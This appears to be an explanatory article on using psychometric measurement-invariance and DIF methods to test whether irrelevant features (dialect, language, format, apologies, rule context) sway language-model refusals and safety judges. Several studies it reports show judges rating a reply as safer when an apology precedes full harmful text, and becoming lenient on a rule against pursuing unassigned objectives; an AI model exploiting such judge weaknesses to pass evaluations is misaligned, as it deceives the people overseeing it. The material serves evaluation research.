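# Measurement invariance tests for irrelevant influences on language model judgments

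## Model judgments, irrelevant features and prompt-perturbation studies

Measurement invariance tests are statistical methods for checking whether a test works the same way for different groups of people. They come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. For example, a mathematics question about baseball may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. Language models make many decisions about what is safe, and these can similarly change with a text's language, dialect or layout even when its content stays the same. Researchers have mostly studied this by changing one feature of an input and counting how often the decision changes. A few, mostly since 2026, have also used psychometric methods.

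Judgments here means three kinds of model decision. A model that receives a request either helps or refuses. A model that reads a text, such as a forum post or another model's reply, labels it harmful or harmless. A model can also grade an answer, for example on a scale of 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers. Researchers call a model in this last role a judge, and often use the word for models that label harm too. To measure how often a model refuses, developers usually have a second model label its replies. Judges also supply the reward signal when developers train new models, so a judge's biases can pass unnoticed into the models it is meant to audit, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge*.

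### What makes a feature irrelevant

A feature of an input is irrelevant to a judgment, under a given standard, if the standard assigns the same verdict to any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Someone has to specify the standard, because the input text doesn't determine it. Xu and colleagues give a formal version for scores, under the standard that only factual content and logical structure count. Let $T$ be a change to an answer that preserves both. An unbiased judge satisfies $E(s(T(x))) = E(s(x))$, where $s$ is the score, $x$ the input and $E$ the average over repeated runs.

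This approach still leaves some cases unclear. One of the seven features is a note appended to the answer, such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful", which leaves the answer itself unchanged. If the judge's job is to grade the content, the note is irrelevant. But a grader who was unsure about the content could reasonably treat the opinion of many reviewers as evidence. A usable standard therefore has to specify both what would make the verdict right and what evidence the judge may use to reach it.

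*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label 20 short messages for toxicity and anger. Each message was written in both standard American English and African American English, with the same propositional content. If toxicity depends only on what a message means, any difference in toxicity labels within a pair is bias. Deployed filters do show gaps between dialects, in both directions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters that screen prompts for image generators and found that one over-flagged harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful prompts phrased in African American English.

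Yet a judge that ignored dialect would do badly, because dialect affects what words mean. A term that is an insult from a stranger may be a greeting among friends. Sabadin (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, notes that automated systems can rate well-known drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, which is roughly what one would expect from a filter that reacts to vocabulary. The judge should use dialect to work out the meaning and then disregard it. A fair test pair therefore has to match in meaning, which is harder to arrange than a match in wording.

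The user's stated profession is even harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose someone writes that they are an intensive-care nurse and asks what dose of insulin would be fatal. The profession is irrelevant if the model should give everyone the same information, but it is evidence about intent if the model should refuse when misuse is likely. The strength of that evidence depends on who makes the claim. Say that 2% of people who ask the question mean harm, and that 30% of the harmless askers mention being a nurse, compared with 10% of the harmful ones. Among those who mention it, the share who mean harm drops to about 0.7%. But nobody checks the claim. If people learn that it works and 60% of the harmful askers start making it, the share rises to nearly 4%, and the claim becomes evidence of harmful intent.

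A standard based on public opinion might give little weight to intent. In the user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variance in participants' ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the asker's intent for 0.04%. People may simply dislike refusals, no matter who is being refused.

Unlike profession, race is a feature that most standards would exclude whether or not it correlated with anything. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies 706 sentence openings, such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as", that a model completed for users with some stated identities and refused to complete for others. That count alone would prove little, because with about six responses per prompt, a model that refused at random would also produce mixed results. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in refusal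 rates between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White, which was more than eleven standard errors. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that whether models refused a toxic request also depended on which demographic group the request was about. That group is irrelevant under a standard of equal treatment, but it may be relevant under one that weighs the risk of real violence against each group.

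Whether a fictional frame matters depends on the type of harm, so no single rule about fiction covers every case. If a character in a story recites a working synthesis for a nerve agent, the reader still gets the synthesis, and the frame makes no difference. If a villain in a novel uses a racial slur, the author is depicting racism, and the frame is most of what distinguishes the passage from abuse.

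The language of a request should be irrelevant under almost any standard of harm, provided the translation keeps the meaning, which is a demanding condition. Sabadin tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that 51 of the 55 combinations were worse than native speakers at distinguishing harmful uses of language from those that only look harmful. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Sabadin also found that reporting only false alarms can make a language that a system handles poorly look the most fairly treated. For example, a filter that flags nothing in Arabic produces no false alarms for Arabic speakers, even though it misses all harmful content in that language.

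Length is a difficult feature to handle in scoring because padding is irrelevant to quality but missing content matters, and word count doesn't distinguish between them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models on pairs where one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five correctly picked the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

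### How a perturbation study works

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated the testing of 12 suspected biases in judge models, and later studies follow much the same steps. The researchers choose a feature, collect ordinary inputs, and make a second version of each input that differs only in that feature. They do this either by inserting a fixed phrase or by having a language model rewrite the text. The judge then evaluates both versions, and the researchers compare the verdicts. Inserting a phrase leaves the rest of the input unchanged, but rewriting can introduce other changes, so it needs to be checked. Xu and colleagues had people rate answers before and after two kinds of prose rewrite and found that the rated quality did not drop.

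The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of inputs on which the verdict changed:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(s_i' \neq s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the verdict on the original version of input $i$, $s_i'$ is the verdict on the changed version, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. For numerical scores, researchers often add the average shift, which is the mean of $s_i' - s_i$, or the mean absolute deviation, which ignores the sign of each difference. These measures can give very different results. If a change raises two scores out of ten by one point, lowers two others by one point and leaves the rest the same, the flip rate is 40%, the mean absolute deviation is 0.4 and the average shift is zero.

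Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the flip rate when the grading instructions changed but the graded answer did not. When they listed the grade descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on a benchmark of 2,780 responses, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.29 points. The much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 46.2%. The order of the list carries no information about the answer, so these changes show the influence of an irrelevant feature. Their largest figure for GPT-4o on that benchmark, 45.5%, is harder to interpret because it came from adding a reference answer worth 5 points to the instructions. Earlier research had found that such answers make judges more accurate, so some of those flips are probably corrections.

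A flip rate also needs a baseline, because many judges give different verdicts on repeated runs of the same input. If a judge labels a given text harmful on a proportion $p$ of runs, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% at $p = 0.1$. A study that ran each version once would report an 18% flip rate on such texts even if the feature had no effect. If the feature raised the proportion to 0.3, the expected flip rate would be 34%, and only the part above 18% would be due to the feature. Studies can measure the baseline by also running the unchanged input repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses 50 trials and criticises earlier work on judge bias for running only one per condition.

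### Apologies, list formats and long rulesets

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports the most direct test of judges on safety. The researchers used 576 prompts on misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, self-harm and sexually explicit content, with 2,303 pairs of model replies. Eleven judges from five model families picked the safer reply in each pair or called a tie. The researchers then tested five changes: an apology at the start of a reply, a fake source, a friendly offer of further help, a longer rewording of the reply, and a swap in the order in which the judge saw the two replies.

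One test compared each reply with a tampered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The researchers measured the net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons the tampered copy won minus the percentage it lost. The other test compared replies from two different models, as in a real evaluation, and measured how far tampering with one model's replies moved that model's overall win rate. The apology and the order had the largest effects.

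| Judge | Apology, against own copy | Apology, two models | Order, against own copy | Order, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
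| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |

Positive numbers mean that the judge favoured the apology, or the reply it saw first. In the apology, the chatbot says it cannot respond, but the full harmful text follows. GPT-4 Turbo still picked the apologetic copy as safer almost every time. The effect fell to 15 points when the other reply came from a different model. That comparison is the better guide to practice, and the effect is still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. Longer wording changed the win rates between models by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

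These figures are net differences, not flip rates, so opposite changes cancel, and a judge that chose at random between the copies would score zero. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant accept this deliberately, reasoning that a judge that misses ties evenly favours neither side. They also reran the judges with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its votes, but no judge's overall win rates moved by as much as one point, so noise is very unlikely to explain the apology effect.

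Overall agreement with human annotators ranged from 62% to 71% and did not predict which judges were robust. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant offer a plausible reason. If 80% of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that merely detects apologies will agree with the humans most of the time. A panel of three judges with opposite leanings reduced the effects but did not remove them. All eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

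In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Koo, Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft searched cases where a judge disagreed with human raters for features that might explain the disagreement, whereas Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had chosen their features in advance. They then took cases where the judge and humans agreed, edited the answers to add a feature, and counted reversals. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the search used 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch from five public preference datasets. The mean reversal rates were 28.6% for recasting an answer as a comprehensive list, 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. The 28.6% is for the list format alone, though the article's summary line gives it as the mean over all five features. The unweighted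 mean of the five is about 16%. For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4% of judgments, and changes in length, tested separately, reversed 36.6%.

Using human preference as the standard is an advantage over using a list of biases drawn up by the experimenter, but some reversals may still not reflect bias. An answer recast as a comprehensive list may really be more comprehensive, in which case some human raters would change their minds too. The reversals are also counted from cases where the judge had agreed with the humans. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, some of those agreements happened by chance, and rerunning the judge on the unedited answers would reverse a few of them.

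*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), the third study, varied how many other rules the judge saw, while keeping the text under judgment and its style the same. It used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Six judges (Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) decided whether each exchange broke a rule, both with the rule more or less on its own and with all 57 in view. The researchers repeated every call five times.

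In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. In another exchange, which Liao and colleagues describe on the project's website, an AI model urges a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B marked this as a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but found no violation when given all 57.

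Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change of this sort, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as the rule to be warm, but all six judges also became more lenient about a rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

Liao and colleagues also report an inconsistency rate, which is the share of exchanges where the verdict on the whole ruleset differs from the verdict obtained by checking each rule separately and counting any violation as a violation of the set. It rises from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Noise alone would cause some increase. Suppose no rule is actually broken, each check of a single rule wrongly returns "yes" 2% of the time, and the surrounding rules have no influence. Two independent passes would then disagree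 about 8% of the time with two rules and about 43% of the time with 57. The increase is therefore weak evidence that context matters. The rule-by-rule comparison is much stronger evidence, because this kind of noise would change verdicts in both directions and nearly all the observed changes go in one direction.

The presence of other rules may not be an irrelevant feature, since lawyers read a statute as a whole and one clause can properly limit another. Liao and colleagues grant this, but they object that the judges settle such conflicts silently when the people who wrote the rules could have settled them in writing. One of their experiments supports that reading. They had a model rewrite the ruleset to reduce ambiguity, and the two best versions both added explicit priorities and exemptions. With the same judge, these versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges consistent and only 4.0%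 inconsistent. This suggests that at least part of the inconsistency arose because the original rules did not determine the verdict. Part of it also came from the judge, since further training of Gemma 4 on the original rules cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%.

### Items, traits and logits

How often a verdict flips depends on the input as well as the judge. Most models will refuse a request for help with a murder however it is formatted, but adding or removing a comma may change their verdict on a borderline request. Psychometricians account for this with a model that assigns separate numbers to the test-taker and the question.

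The data form a table, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calls the response matrix. Each row is a test-taker, each column is an item, and each cell records one response. In a refusal test, the test-takers are usually language models, the items are prompts, and a cell holds 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. The chapter lists one such table, for the benchmark JailbreakBench, with 18 rows and 100 columns. Researchers choose what counts as a row. When a model works inside software that plans its steps and runs its tools, the row describes the combination, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. In a grading study, the rows may be the graded texts, with the rating criteria as items.

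Item response theory assumes that an unobserved quantity, the latent trait $\theta$, drives a test-taker's responses to many items. In an exam, $\theta$ might be mathematical ability, and in a refusal test it might be caution. Researchers infer caution from the pattern of refusals, assuming that a single number per model accounts for most of the pattern.

Traits can take any value but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the theory uses logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 is 0 logits, 0.73 is 1 logit, 0.88 is 2 and 0.95 is 3. The same change in logits changes a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. For example, an influence that lowers the logit of refusal by 0.5 reduces a model's refusal rate from 50% to 38% on a borderline prompt, but only from 95% to 92% on a blatantly harmful one. The number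 of judgments an influence flips therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the size of the influence.

Ordinary regressions can also report effects in logits. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) regressed refusals on the model, task, phrasing and assigned persona. The persona "Black" had a coefficient of 2.62 logits and "White" had one of 2.18, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 14 and 9 relative to the baseline persona. The model had the largest effect. Two Qwen models had coefficients of −19.34 relative to Llama 2 13B, so extreme that they must have almost never refused.

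The two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker with trait $\theta$ responds 1 to an item:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns logits back into probabilities. The parameter $b$ is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which the probability is exactly one half. The name comes from exams. For refusals, a high $b$ means that only very cautious models refuse the prompt. The parameter $a$ is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. Take three invented prompts and three models with caution 0, 1 and 2:

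| Prompt | $a$ | $b$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| How to pick a lock | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| How much of a painkiller is fatal | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The first two prompts differ only in difficulty, and every model is more likely to refuse the bomb question than the lock-picking question. The lock-picking and painkiller questions have the same difficulty, and the middle model refuses each half the time. But the painkiller question separates the models far better. A single refusal of it is good evidence that a model is cautious, whereas even the least cautious model refuses the lock-picking question about a quarter of the time. If all items share the same $a$, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, which is older and simpler.

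Software estimates $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ by searching for the values that make the observed table of responses most probable. Only the difference $\theta - b$ enters the formula, so adding 2 to every model's caution and to every prompt's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The software therefore needs a convention to choose between equally good solutions, and the usual one sets the trait's average across test-takers to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. This is harmless with one group of test-takers, but if there are two groups, such as the same models answering in English and in Thai, and the software sets both averages to 0, any real difference in caution between the languages will appear as a difference in the difficulty of the prompts.

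## Measurement invariance and how it differs from giving the same answer

Suppose a group of models refuses 60% of the prompts in a safety test in English and 50% of the same prompts in Thai. The models may be generally less cautious in Thai, or they may refuse fewer prompts only because the translator chose milder words for a few of them. Measurement invariance distinguishes these cases, which a flip rate does not, because it allows the trait to differ between groups and requires only that test-takers with the same level of the trait respond alike.

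### Meredith's definition

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. A response $X$ is invariant across groups if

$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

for every response, trait level and group. Here $\theta$ is the trait, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution function, which fixes how probable each response is. Someone who already knows a test-taker's trait would therefore learn nothing more about the response from hearing which group the test-taker belongs to. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, point out that $X$ can be the response to one item or the score on a whole test. The same definition therefore underlies both DIF tests, which take items one at a time, and multi-group factor analysis, which compares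 a whole set of items at once.

For refusals, the distribution is determined by a single number, the probability of refusing. Invariance then means that each prompt has the same curve, with the same $a$ and $b$, in every group.

When a judge grades on a scale, invariance requires more than equal averages. Suppose a judge always gives 3 out of 5 to English answers of a certain quality, but gives equally good Swahili answers 1 or 5 with equal probability. The average is 3 in both languages, but a company that publishes only answers scoring 4 or more will publish none of the English ones and half of the Swahili ones. Meredith also defines a weaker form of invariance, which requires only equal averages and equal spread at each trait level. Meredith includes equal spread because, without it, equally qualified applicants would have unequal chances of being hired.

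Invariance refers to a particular way of dividing the test-takers. A test can be invariant between men and women but fail once the researcher also divides them by age. Similarly, a set of prompts that is invariant across layouts may still fail across dialects.

The perturbation standard, that a judgment should not change when only the irrelevant feature does, compares a judge only with itself and does not involve $\theta$. For yes-or-no judgments, the two standards can be related by treating the models as test-takers and the feature as the group, so that each model answers once with the feature and once without it. If the feature changes no model's probability of refusing any prompt, then every prompt works as before and no model's caution has changed. But if every model becomes less cautious, the models will give different answers even though invariance holds. Giving the same answer therefore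 requires both no DIF and no shift in the trait.

Psychometricians developed measurement invariance for situations where a difference in the trait is a legitimate finding. Wu and colleagues use the example of a 1999 international mathematics test. An education ministry reading the results wants to know whether its pupils have fallen behind, and it can trust a difference between countries only if the test works the same way in each. By contrast, a developer who checks whether layout affects refusals hopes to find no difference.

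### Impact, and two kinds of DIF

Impact is a real difference between groups in the trait. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, a report for the American testing organisation ETS, separate it from DIF with the advice to "compare the comparable". In an invented example, 80% of the developer Alder's models are cautious, but only 30% of the developer Birch's are. Cautious models refuse a certain prompt 80% of the time and the others refuse it 30% of the time, whoever built them. Alder's models therefore refuse the prompt 70% of the time overall, and Birch's refuse it 45% of the time. The whole 25-point gap is impact, because equally cautious models refuse the prompt at the same rate.

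A prompt can also have clear DIF when the overall rates are equal. Suppose Alder's cautious models refused the prompt only 50% of the time and its other models 25%, while Birch's refusal rates did not change. Both developers would then have an overall refusal rate of 45%, so comparing those rates would not detect the DIF.

The design of *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power from some people to others, reflects a similar concern about levels. *PowerBench* cites earlier findings that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones, and infers that the overall refusal rate is a trait of the model. Its analysis therefore focuses on how refusals vary across comparable requests and puts little weight on the overall rate.

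DIF is uniform if it pushes responses in the same direction at every trait level. In the two-parameter model, this means the difficulty $b$ differs between groups but the discrimination $a$ does not. If both groups have $a = 1$ and the Thai version of a prompt has a difficulty 0.5 higher than the English version, then every model's log-odds of refusing the prompt in Thai are 0.5 lower than we would predict from its caution in Thai.

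DIF is non-uniform if its size or direction depends on the trait, which happens when $a$ differs. The invented question about how much of a painkiller is fatal had $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. Suppose translation lowers $a$ to 1 and does not change $b$. A model with caution 0 now refuses 27% of the time instead of 5%, a model with caution 2 refuses 73% of the time instead of 95%, and a model with caution 1 still refuses half the time. The average refusal rate of the three models stays the same, but the question is much worse at distinguishing between them. A DIF test that checks only for a change in difficulty could miss this.

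### Ten prompts and three features

An invented example shows what each kind of measurement can detect. A test has ten prompts, all with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the models that take it all have a caution of 0. Each model therefore refuses each prompt with probability 0.5 and refuses five of the ten on average. Three features change the prompts in different ways:

- Feature A lowers the logit of refusal by 0.5 on all ten prompts.
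- Feature B lowers it by 1.5 on four prompts and leaves six alone.
- Feature C raises it by 1 on five prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other five.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | 0.38 on all ten | 0.18 on four, 0.50 on six | 0.73 on five, 0.27 on five |
| Expected refusals out of ten | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Average shift per prompt | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0 |
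| Flip rate, independent runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate, same random numbers | 12% | 13% | 23% |
| Trait shift estimated from the total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| DIF at equal estimated trait | none | −1.0 on four, +0.5 on six | +1 on five, −1 on five |

A and B have nearly the same average shift, lowering the number of refusals by about 1.2 and 1.3. The average therefore doesn't distinguish A's mild effect on every prompt from B's severe effect on a few. It also doesn't detect C at all, although C affects every prompt.

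The flip rate depends on how the researchers handle randomness. If they run each version once, independently, noise hides the feature's effect completely. A model that refuses the original prompt half the time will disagree with an independent second run half the time, whatever the feature does, so the flip rate is 50% for all three features and would be 50% with no feature at all. If the software instead reuses the same random numbers for both versions, a verdict changes only when the feature causes the change, and the flip rates are 12%, 13% and 23%. C then stands out, but the researchers still can't distinguish A from B unless they break the rates down by prompt.

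DIF analysis detects C easily. The total number of refusals is the same with and without the feature, so the estimated caution is also the same, and at equal caution five prompts are refused more often with the feature and five less often. These changes cancel out in the total only because the models have a caution of 0. A model with a caution of 2 would refuse about 0.4 fewer prompts with the feature, and a model with a caution of −2 about 0.4 more. A study that compared average refusal rates could therefore find opposite effects in cautious and incautious models, even though the feature acts on both in the same way.

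Feature B shows why the choice of comparison matters. If the analyst estimates caution from all ten prompts, the models seem to have become less cautious by about 0.5. Relative to that lower level, the four affected prompts look about 1 logit too low, and the other six look about 0.5 logits too high even though Feature B did not affect them. Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* shows the same pattern in a plot of test items, and removes the spurious DIF by drawing the line of comparison through anchors, which are items that the analyst has reason to think are unaffected. With the six unaffected prompts as anchors, the trait shift disappears and the four affected prompts show their true DIF of −1.5.

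With feature A, DIF analysis flags no prompts, whichever anchors are used. Only $\theta - b$ enters the formula, so raising every prompt's difficulty by 0.5 gives the same probabilities as lowering every model's caution by 0.5, and no amount of data on these prompts could separate the two. DIF analysis compares models at equal levels of caution, so it attributes the whole change to caution.

In a school test, this is usually the sensible reading. If pupils in one country do worse on every question by the same amount, the simplest explanation is that they know less mathematics. But suppose feature A is a request to answer in a structured data format, and the models comply with more dangerous requests of every kind when a prompt includes it. A developer could truthfully report that no prompt showed DIF by format, even though the format had made the models easier to misuse. A DIF test of this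 kind can't detect an influence that acts equally on all items, so anyone who reports one should also report the trait shift, with its margin of error.

The trait shift is more informative for language models than for pupils. Pupils in two countries are different people, so a gap between them could have many causes. When the same models answer both versions, any shift beyond chance must come from something that changed between the versions. If only the feature changed, the shift measures its effect directly. A trait shift is also easier to detect than DIF. With 40 such models answering each prompt once in each version, and independent answers, the standard error is about 0.45 logits for a single prompt but only about 0.14 for a shift common to all ten prompts. Feature A's effect would therefore be clear in the total but hard to distinguish from chance on any one prompt.

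The match between A and a trait shift is exact only because all ten prompts have the same discrimination. A drop of 0.5 in caution lowers the logit by 0.5 on a prompt with $a = 1$, but by 1.5 on a prompt with $a = 3$. If a feature lowered both logits by 0.5, a large enough study would find some DIF. The only influences that DIF tests can't detect at all are those that shift each prompt's logit in proportion to its discrimination.

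### Who takes the test

Studies of language models have used several arrangements of test-takers, items and groups, and a violation means something different in each.

| Test-takers | Items | Groups | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Prompts | Versions of the prompts, such as languages | The feature affects this prompt more or less than the others |
| Models | Prompts | Developers | Equally cautious models from different developers treat this prompt differently |
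| Graded texts | Judges, criteria or grading prompts | Kinds of text, such as dialects | This judge or criterion scores equally good texts differently |
| Humans and models | Questions | Human or model | The same answer indicates different things in humans and models |

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats models as test-takers and the prompt's language as the group. This arrangement is the closest to a perturbation study, and the ten-prompt example also used it. If a prompt has DIF in Thai, the models refuse it more or less often than expected from their general caution in Thai.

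Grouping models by developer doesn't test the effect of an irrelevant feature, because all the models see the same prompts. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A difference in overall safety between the two companies' models would be impact. DIF would mean that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same general tendency to refuse differ in how likely they are to refuse a particular request. That would matter to a buyer who wants to know if two models with equal scores are interchangeable. It wouldn't show that either model had responded to something irrelevant, and Stewart and colleagues stress that a DIF flag does not establish why a difference occurs.

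Treating the graded texts as test-takers fits the everyday idea of a biased judge. Here $\theta$ is the quality or harmfulness of a text, and several judges each give a verdict on it. If one judge rates texts in African American English as more toxic than the other judges' verdicts would predict, that judge has DIF. But the estimate of each text's toxicity comes from the judges themselves, so if they all overrate dialect texts by the same amount, their shared bias will appear in the estimates as higher toxicity. This is another instance of feature A, and it is a serious risk because judges trained on similar data may well share a bias. To detect it, the researcher needs evidence from outside the panel, such as ratings by people who speak the dialect, or pairs of texts that match in meaning.

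In that arrangement the models are the measuring instruments, while in the arrangements with prompts they are the subjects being measured. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) observes that research on fairness in machine learning usually treats models as instruments and people as subjects, and that benchmarks reverse the roles. It also argues against assuming invariance between models, because developers train them on different data. If a developer has trained a model heavily on legal questions, a high score on those questions is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score would be for another model.

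Sühr and colleagues compared people with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they gave a standard personality questionnaire 100 times, treating the runs as a population. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, meaning that the trait accounted for about 36% of the variance in the answers. Among the GPT-4 runs, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. This violation of invariance means that agreeing with the statement is not the same evidence about GPT-4 as it is about a person, so comparing their average scores would have no clear meaning.

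The result is less decisive about GPT-4 than it looks, because repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, whereas 470 people really differ in how open-minded they are. Even a model with a perfectly stable personality would therefore show low loadings across its runs. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that invariance also failed when they created variety in other ways, such as by giving the model different personas.

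Responses can also be grouped by the persona the model simulates. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a language model simulate male and female survey respondents. The items related to the trait in much the same way for both groups, but there was only limited support for the claim that simulated men and women with the same trait level gave the same answers on average. A violation here concerns how the model portrays people. It could reflect a stereotype or accurately copy a difference in how real men and women use the scale, and only data from real people would show which.

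### Whether a prompt variant is a group

Researchers disagree about treating versions of a prompt as the groups, the arrangement that matters most for irrelevant features. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026; first appeared in 2025) treats differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability, or how stable a measurement is. On this view, rewordings of a prompt are like parallel forms of an exam, and a researcher should check that they give consistent results. The guide reserves invariance testing for comparisons between humans and models, or between different models.

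There is a good case for treating differences between prompt wordings as noise rather than as violations of measurement invariance. A researcher who writes 50 wordings of a question rarely cares about any particular one. The wordings are a sample from everything the researcher might have written, so the variation between them can be estimated and averaged out. Meredith's definition also starts from a population of individuals and a rule that selects some of them, and changing a list from letters to numbers doesn't select anyone. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) found that small language models were sensitive to prompts in highly idiosyncratic ways. If each model reacts to a new wording in its own way, the wording has no common effect on an item for a DIF test to detect.

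The first argument for treating variants as groups is that the definition is broad. Meredith calls the precise nature of the grouping variable "immaterial", and Wu and colleagues count as groups people who received different interventions and the same people at different times. A model that answers in two formats is much like a person tested twice. Researchers can also easily resolve the difficulty about selection by counting each combination of a model and a version as a separate test-taker. Test-takers that share a model are then related, and the statistics have to allow for that.

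Some features also matter in practice because they don't average out for the people who encounter them. A Thai speaker gets the Thai version of the model's caution every time, even if the average over many languages is stable. Reliability statistics can miss effects of this kind. If a format lowers every model's caution by 0.5, the models keep their order and their distances from one another, so the correlation between their caution in the two formats is 1. Lin also asks researchers to compare averages across variants, which would reveal feature A. Comparing average totals would still miss feature C, which changes results on individual prompts but not the total.

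The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that a model has a certain level of caution, and the wording is incidental, then variation between wordings is a matter of reliability. If the claim is that models are less cautious in Thai than in English, then the languages are groups, and the researcher needs to know that the prompts measure caution the same way in both. In a note to the table of requirements, Lin accepts that invariance "may need to be established" when researchers compare scores across systematically varied prompts.

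Reliability analyses and DIF tests both need variants that match in meaning, because neither can distinguish a model that reacted to the wording from one that responded correctly to a different question. *The Unsampled Truth* calls this match a premise that nobody can verify exhaustively, and limits its variants to wordings that a researcher might realistically have used.

### Why a flagged item may be a fair one

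Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for item bias. DIF usually arises because a test measures more than one thing. If two groups have the same level of the overall trait but differ in some minor skill, the items that draw on that skill will show DIF. Meredith argued more generally that group differences in relatively unimportant factors would produce apparent item bias. Whether an item with DIF is really unfair depends on whether the test is supposed to measure the minor skill.

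Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text. Their data covered 42,180 items from American state tests in English and mathematics, for pupils aged roughly 8 to 17, with DIF statistics for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or English learners and other pupils. They then used a standard technique that divides each prediction among the words of the text, to find which words moved the prediction towards one group or the other.

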